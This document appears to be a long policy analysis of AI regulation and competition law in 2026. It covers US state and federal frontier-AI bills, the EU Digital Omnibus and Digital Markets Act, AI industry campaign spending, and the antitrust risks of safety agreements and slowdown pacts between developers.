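Illinois then brought audits back with SB 315. The bill passed with broad support, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that when Governor Pritzker signed it, he said many people in Washington were "captive to special interests". A simple race to the bottom between states can't explain why a third state chose the strictest law.

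A weaker version of the theory is that states without much of an AI industry may find it easier to regulate one. California has more frontier developers to lose than Illinois does, and Michigan, which has few, is also considering mandatory audits. But timing is an equally good explanation, because Illinois acted after Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model, when both politicians and developers were taking the risks more seriously.

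### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In Europe, the pressure to change the laws came mainly from competition between economies. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and named heavy regulation of technology as one cause. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, promising simpler rules and lower costs, and the European Parliament adopted it in June 2026.

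The Omnibus gave developers of stand-alone high-risk systems another 16 months to comply, and companies that put high-risk AI inside products another 12. Lawmakers extended the deadlines partly to improve competitiveness and partly because the technical standards were late.

This relief can be worth a lot to a small company. At the highest price in the 2021 study, a company that needs a new quality management system would pay €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Waiting 16 months saves it €95,200 in maintenance. If its money would otherwise earn 8% a year, paying the €330,000 later is worth about another €32,000. The total benefit is roughly €127,000, and the company may save more if it can use the simplified system.

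But the company still has to buy the system. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that they only gave Brussels more time, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and a later deadline doesn't change those demands. She is right about the larger part of the cost. The delay also rewards companies that put off complying, since those that prepared early have already spent the money. If companies expect another postponement, many will wait again.

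People who want stricter rules can make the opposite criticism, that the Omnibus makes job applicants and borrowers wait 16 months longer for protection. But the competitiveness campaign won very little for developers of the most capable models, whose duties stayed the same.

### Congress and the state laws

American developers have tried to replace state laws with a single federal one. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. But the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

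The next major proposal offered federal standards in return for overriding state laws. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. California would also lose its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

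The draft copied much of the state laws, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the definition of a catastrophe, but it was stricter in two ways. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft required audits twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois. It also allowed fines of up to $1 million a day.

Daily fines could be large enough to change a developer's decision. In the earlier example, a developer needed another $25 million of incentive to run an extra month of testing, far more than the states' fines for a first violation. If skipping the test broke the federal rules for 30 days, the maximum fine would be $30 million. That would be enough if the developer thought it had at least an 83% chance of having to pay the full amount (25 divided by 30).

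Safety groups objected to the freeze. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said states had done far more to protect children and consumers. Many of those state laws concern the use of AI and would probably survive, but the boundary between use and development is unclear. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide methods with children might force a developer to change how it trains its model, and a court would have to decide whether the law regulates development or use.

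Carson's objection is harder to answer. Illinois could add audits because California's law left it free to do so. During a three-year freeze, no state could pass a law to address a new danger from how developers build their models, so any such law would have to come from Congress.

Three of the draft's six sponsors were Democrats, but other House Democrats rejected it within hours. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill taken from the larger draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size. Congress did not pass it before the elections.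 In late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing in time was a fairly weak one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced models and clarify when developers are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan wants outside experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. This would go further than the Illinois audits, which check whether a company keeps its own promises.

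President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and can veto any bill. The morning after the elections, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats could have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes a bill usually needs to pass the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives.

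Hashim still expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. He thinks the defeat might persuade Trump to sign it. By contrast, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes from the veto that only light regulation can pass. The voting arithmetic supports Londono's view unless Trump changes his mind, either on his own or because of an accident. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which Trump would find harder to veto.

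Any federal law may leave much state regulation in place. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing even if Congress sets a national standard.

### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have spent heavily to influence these decisions, but not all on the same side. Two networks of super PACs, which are groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, fought over the 2026 campaign:

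| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit |
| New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |

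Most of these figures come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, which puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger figure of more than $180 million, but it counts what AI companies and their leaders donated, including to groups that don't disclose their donors. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the elections. Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic donated on the condition that the money not go towards elections.

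Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, so his primary was the closest thing to a direct test. He lost, even though more AI money supported him than opposed him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result gave other politicians little reason to avoid the subject. Sledge put the two networks' spending at $21.3 million on this race and $50.7 million on all the primaries. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

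Leading the Future's most expensive effort in such a race also failed. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans lost in many places for reasons unrelated to AI, so her defeat doesn't prove that the spending backfired. Even so, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

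Lobbying attracts less attention and may work better. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million. These sums are small for the companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

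Lobbying totals don't show what a company asked for. Public First has spent money in support of regulation, contrary to Steinhauser's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic might support regulation to raise its rivals' costs. Its model law for frontier developers applies only to the largest ones, so it would do little to keep start-ups out. It could still burden large competitors that have done less about safety, and it would keep them from undercutting Anthropic.

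Rivalry between firms has pushed the laws toward both looser and stricter rules. Developers' opposition helped remove the strictest duties from the early state bills. Later, developers disagreed with one another, which gave lawmakers who wanted to regulate an ally in the industry.

### Did Europe export its rules?

Competition can also spread strict rules. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad. Global companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere, and foreign governments may then copy the rules because their own companies already follow them.

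American frontier laws resemble the EU's in their use of safety frameworks, risk assessments, incident reports and a compute threshold. CSIS argues that the two sides developed these ideas together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP while EU negotiators were still writing their rules for frontier models. The order became a reference point for the negotiators, who then chose a threshold ten times lower.

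Many of the same people were also involved in AI policy in both California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and the report that Governor Newsom commissioned. The same few developers lobbied in both places, and some of the same philanthropists funded campaign groups there.

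The differences between the laws support CSIS's account. None of the three states adopted the EU's lower threshold or its rules on manipulation and fundamental rights, though some probably would have if they had been copying Brussels. SB 1047 also proposed duties that EU lawmakers had never considered. The Brussels effect looks stronger in laws on how AI is used. South Korea's "high-impact" category is much like the EU's high-risk one, and Colorado passed a similar law in 2024, though it later retreated.

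Companies could still spread EU rules without help from lawmakers. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a test it runs for the Commission also covers the model Americans use. Paperwork and access are easier to separate by jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic keep different documents for different laws, and Meta has excluded Europeans from a product altogether. EU rules on testing and security against theft should therefore spread the most, and rules on reports and labels the least.

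### The argument about China

Opponents of strict AI rules often say that such rules would help China overtake the United States. This objection is good only if the rules would noticeably slow American developers, leave Chinese developers free to continue, and make the United States lose a lead worth more than the added safety.

How much a testing rule slows developers depends on whether they can train their next model during the tests. Suppose American developers lead by six months, and a law adds a month of testing before each release. If training continues during the tests, every release comes a month later and the lead shrinks to five months and stays there. If each test also delays the next training run by a month, and developers release three generations a year, they lose three months of their lead every year and have none left after two years. Lawmakers can avoid most of this cumulative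 delay by letting training continue unless a test finds something dangerous. But some of the most serious risks arise inside the company before release, and a rule that addressed them might have to stop training.

China's checks on chatbots mostly concern what a model says, so they would do little to offset an American rule on severe risks. Some safety duties, however, would help the United States keep its lead, because a developer that protects its model weights from theft also protects them from Chinese competitors. CSIS similarly calls the state laws a "strategic asset" for the federal government.

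The Trump administration has not followed the argument consistently either. It wants the United States to win the AI race and prefers voluntary agreements, such as the White House Accord of September 2026. But its export order in June delayed Anthropic, an American company, more than any state law has.

In autumn 2026 the EU, by contrast, kept its binding duties for frontier models and began to question developers about their safety incidents. The two governments still disagreed about whether the duties should be compulsory, but they had come to agree on much of what a careful developer should do.

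That agreement makes a common US-EU rule plausible, and Smith thinks the new Congress could bring the United States closer to Europe. An agreement with China would be harder. China could join Prime Minister Burnham's proposed G20 compact, and it says its export controls are partly meant to prevent misuse. But each government would need a way to check that the other's developers were obeying, and neither has yet offered to let foreign inspectors see its most advanced models. A US-EU rule could start without China because it would bind most of the leading developers, but it would come under pressure as soon as Chinese models caught up.

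## Competition law and AI developers

Developers could agree on a common rule without waiting for lawmakers, but competition law may forbid such an agreement. Competition authorities can also change who competes by blocking a merger or forcing a large company to let rivals use its products.

### Partnerships with cloud companies

In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return they received rights such as a share of revenue, a say in some decisions and a degree of exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

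FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, make it costly for a developer to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers they compete with. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Anthropic now has several suppliers of computing power, so the concern about changing suppliers seems more serious for smaller developers.

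Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked whether five deals counted as mergers:

| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Not a merger (May 2024) | Microsoft gained too little influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, but allowed (September 2024) | Inflection, whose staff Microsoft had hired, was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Outside the merger rules (September 2024) | Anthropic's British business was too small |
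| Google and Anthropic | Not a merger (November 2024) | Google gained too little influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a new merger (March 2025) | Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |

In four of the five cases, the authority stopped before assessing whether the deal harmed competition, so the decisions show more about the limits of merger law than about the effects of the partnerships.

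### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Regulators have intervened more forcefully over distribution. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude companies whose main product was an AI assistant, which left Meta's own assistant as the only general chatbot on the service. Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for building that assistant into WhatsApp. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated them too. The European Commission opened its own case that month, at first leaving out Italy to avoid overlap with the Italian case.

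Meta then offered rivals access for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was too high for them to stay in business. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends or until June 2029, as Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Meta had five working days to comply. This was the Commission's first such emergency measure since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026).

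Meta said it would appeal, complaining that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a product that many European businesses pay for. The Commission had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that their chatbots strained its systems, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order should help small developers as well as OpenAI, since newcomers have fewer other ways to reach people. It makes assistants easier to sell but does little to help anyone build a frontier model.

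### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The Commission presumes that a company is one if it meets three conditions:

- It has yearly EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the same platform in at least three EU countries.
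- The platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It has had that many users for three years.

Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals', and they need users' consent to combine personal data from different services. They must let users remove most pre-installed apps and let competing products work with their operating systems. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated violations.

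The EU's Digital Markets Act lists ten types of service, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Generative AI is not on the list, and none of the 22 services that the Commission first designated in 2023 was a chatbot. A chatbot could still qualify as a virtual assistant or a search engine, and the Act also covers AI inside a designated service. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android that its own Gemini has. But the Act's rule for messaging apps only requires WhatsApp to work with other messaging apps, which helps explain why the Commission used ordinary competition law to protect rival chatbots on WhatsApp.

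The Commission defends the Act by arguing that antitrust investigations take years, and that a dominant platform may have driven out its rivals by the time they end. The WhatsApp dispute supports this, since the Commission needed six months to impose even a temporary measure. However, the Commission is not a neutral judge of the Act, because it proposed the Act and enforces it.

The think tank ITIF, whose donors have included large American technology companies, opposes the Act. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* argues that the Act favours Chinese companies because it covers five American gatekeepers but only one Chinese service, TikTok. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours on compliance, equal to 355 engineers working for a year.

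ITIF is right that the burden of the EU's Digital Markets Act falls mostly on American companies, but the Act selects companies by size, and one gatekeeper, Booking, is European. The 355 engineers would be about 0.5% of Meta's workforce. ITIF also notes that Chinese language models raised their share of the world market from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The largest gains were in developing countries, where the Act doesn't apply, so a cheap, capable model explains the growth better than European regulation does. The Act has probably delayed some American products in Europe, but that doesn't show that Chinese developers took the customers.

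### A safety agreement under American law

Suppose three leading developers sign a contract in which each promises not to release a new model until it passes the same test for dangerous biological knowledge. An outside laboratory runs the test, and a developer that breaks the promise pays a penalty.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a developer that decides on its own to wait, but a contract between developers to wait is clearly an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court would then choose between two approaches. Under the "rule of reason", which covers most agreements, the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But it treats a few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification.

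The developers would argue that they had set a quality standard and had not limited output, because any model that passed could go on sale at once and at any price. This argument is reasonable, but a court might focus on the promise by three competitors to keep products off the market.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count in the developers' favour. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the "basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition is good. The developers would do better to argue that the test helps competition, for example by giving hospitals enough confidence to buy AI. It would be harder to defend the test on the grounds that it prevents an attack on people who never bought the product,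 even though that benefit is more important.

Felstead suggests that the developers would be in a somewhat stronger position if each signed a separate contract with the laboratory. But if one developer's failed test also forced the others to stop, a court could still see a joint restraint. The commitments, monitoring and penalties that make a pause more likely to work are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

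### The same agreement under European law

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A safety agreement between AI developers would be just as suspect if it kept them from doing more than the minimum.

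European law has a clearer route to an exception. Article 101(3) allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions, which the developers would have to prove:

| Condition | The developers' agreement |
|---|---|
| It improves products or promotes progress | Likely, if the test detects real dangers |
| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Arguable, since AI users would also be among the victims of an attack |
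| The restriction is indispensable | Likely only if developers would not test properly on their own and the law doesn't already make them |
| Enough competition remains | Likely, since they still compete on price, quality and speed |

In 1999 the Commission set a useful precedent by allowing manufacturers to agree to stop selling the least energy-efficient washing machines. It counted the benefits of less pollution as well as buyers' lower electricity bills. The Commission's current guidelines are stricter and count benefits to society only if the people who gain largely overlap with the product's consumers.

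The wording of the promise could decide the case. Suppose the three models pass after 2, 6 and 14 weeks. Under the original promise, each goes on sale as soon as it passes. If the developers instead promised that nobody would release a model until all three had passed, none would go on sale until week 14, 12 weeks after the first had passed. That delay would be very hard to defend as indispensable, and it would look much more like an output limit to an American court.

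### Sharing findings, setting standards and slowing down

| What developers do | Legal risk | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings, such as a way to bypass safeguards | Low | Leaving out prices, customers and release plans |
| Adopt a common testing standard | Low to moderate | Letting any developer take part, and letting each choose whether to follow it |
| Agree to slow down | High | A law or official order that requires it |

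The hypothetical contract combines the second and third categories, since it makes a standard compulsory and delays any model that fails.

Company lawyers worry that even sharing information could violate antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, told Congress that its members had cautiously discussed how to detect Chinese distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. The legal risk is probably smaller than companies fear. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and much AI safety information is similar.

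Companies have used standards to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire safety association's meeting with supporters, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court ruled that a plastic conduit manufacturer could sue under antitrust law. Large AI developers could similarly design a test that their models would pass easily but open-weight models could not.

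Agreements to slow AI development would matter most in Gan's economic model, but they are also the most likely to be illegal. The White House Accord carries less antitrust risk because it does not limit the speed of development.

### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his call for developers to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division responded favourably. Six days later, four paying customers sued the companies in a federal court in California. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that an agreement to improve AI more slowly makes subscriptions less valuable.

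Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't have to wait for an exemption, and OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the customers treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and seeks an injunction and triple damages.

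The case looks weak unless more evidence emerges. Several executives said they liked an idea, but those statements don't show they agreed on how much to slow down or for how long. The customers would also have to show a loss. Anthropic's later delays are consistent with a decision it made alone, which would be legal. But if the judge lets the case proceed, the customers could demand the companies' private messages, and that prospect may discourage even lawful cooperation.

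### The proposed exemption

A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect some of these agreements. It covers six kinds of risk, including weapons, theft by hostile countries, loss of human control and AI that dangerously improves itself. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House the same day.

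Companies could share information about these risks, or agree to delay the training or release of a model. Before a delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they wanted to reduce and what they planned to restrict. They would not need its permission, and the notice would stay secret. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost solely to reduce the risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk.

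The three developers' testing contract would probably qualify for the exemption because it names a specific danger, but a general promise to slow down might not. The purpose requirement could also be hard to meet, because a company that is ahead, or short of computing power, may profit from a delay that also makes people safer. The exemption would not protect anyone from European law.

AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a tracker of science legislation, lists no action on the Senate bill after its introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it. The antitrust agencies could help sooner by issuing guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. But guidance would not stop customers or state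 governments from suing, which is why Just Security's contributors, who advised the bill's sponsors, prefer a law.

The Trump administration seems unlikely to support a broad antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quoted FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving his personal opinion, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Ferguson thinks these companies want barriers that protect them from newcomers. Critics of corporate power agree with him on this, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

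The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of its own panel of antitrust experts, found that most respondents opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. One respondent worried that if judges accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses. This concern is a good argument for having Congress or a regulator decide when developers must slow down. Companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring, so they would need no exemption.

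### Mergers and break-ups

A merger can remove one reason to neglect safety, but it can also raise prices. In the earlier example of a month's extra testing, merging the two competitors would keep the $10 million of shifted profit inside one company. That company would run the test if it bore at least 40% of the possible harm, down from 60% before the merger. But customers would have one fewer alternative if its prices rose or its product was unreliable. A rule that applied to both companies would have the same effect on testing and keep both competitors.

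Breaking up a developer could increase competition but reduce its safety obligations. If a frontier developer with revenue of $900 million became two independent companies with $450 million each, they might charge less and try different approaches to safety. But both would fall below the $500 million threshold in the state laws, so neither would need a safety framework or an Illinois audit. Each would also have less money to compensate victims. The race models give different results on whether an additional competitor makes a catastrophe more likely.

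Other remedies involve less conflict. Opening WhatsApp to rival chatbots gives customers more choice without adding another company to the race to build frontier models. Making a cloud company sell its stake in a developer would also leave the number of developers unchanged, although the developer might then struggle to pay for chips.

### A suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal reported that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, and that they cited the companies' own leaders as saying that AI could threaten humanity. The customers in the September case also rely on executives' public statements, but they argue that it is illegal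 for developers to slow down together.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Because it covers "unfair" practices, a judge can stop conduct that no other law forbids. This is useful to the non-profits because no statute bans frontier development. They can't win damages, but a judge can order a company to stop.

The non-profits face serious obstacles. They have to show that they lost money or property themselves, though California's highest court has accepted the cost of diverting staff to respond to a harmful practice as such a loss. Judges can also refuse a case that would require them to set complex economic policy, and deciding how fast AI should advance seems a clear example. An order that required only specific safeguards would be easier to defend.

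If the non-profits won a halt, the five companies could obey without breaking antitrust law, because they would be following a court order. Developers outside the case, including Amazon and the Chinese companies, could keep going.
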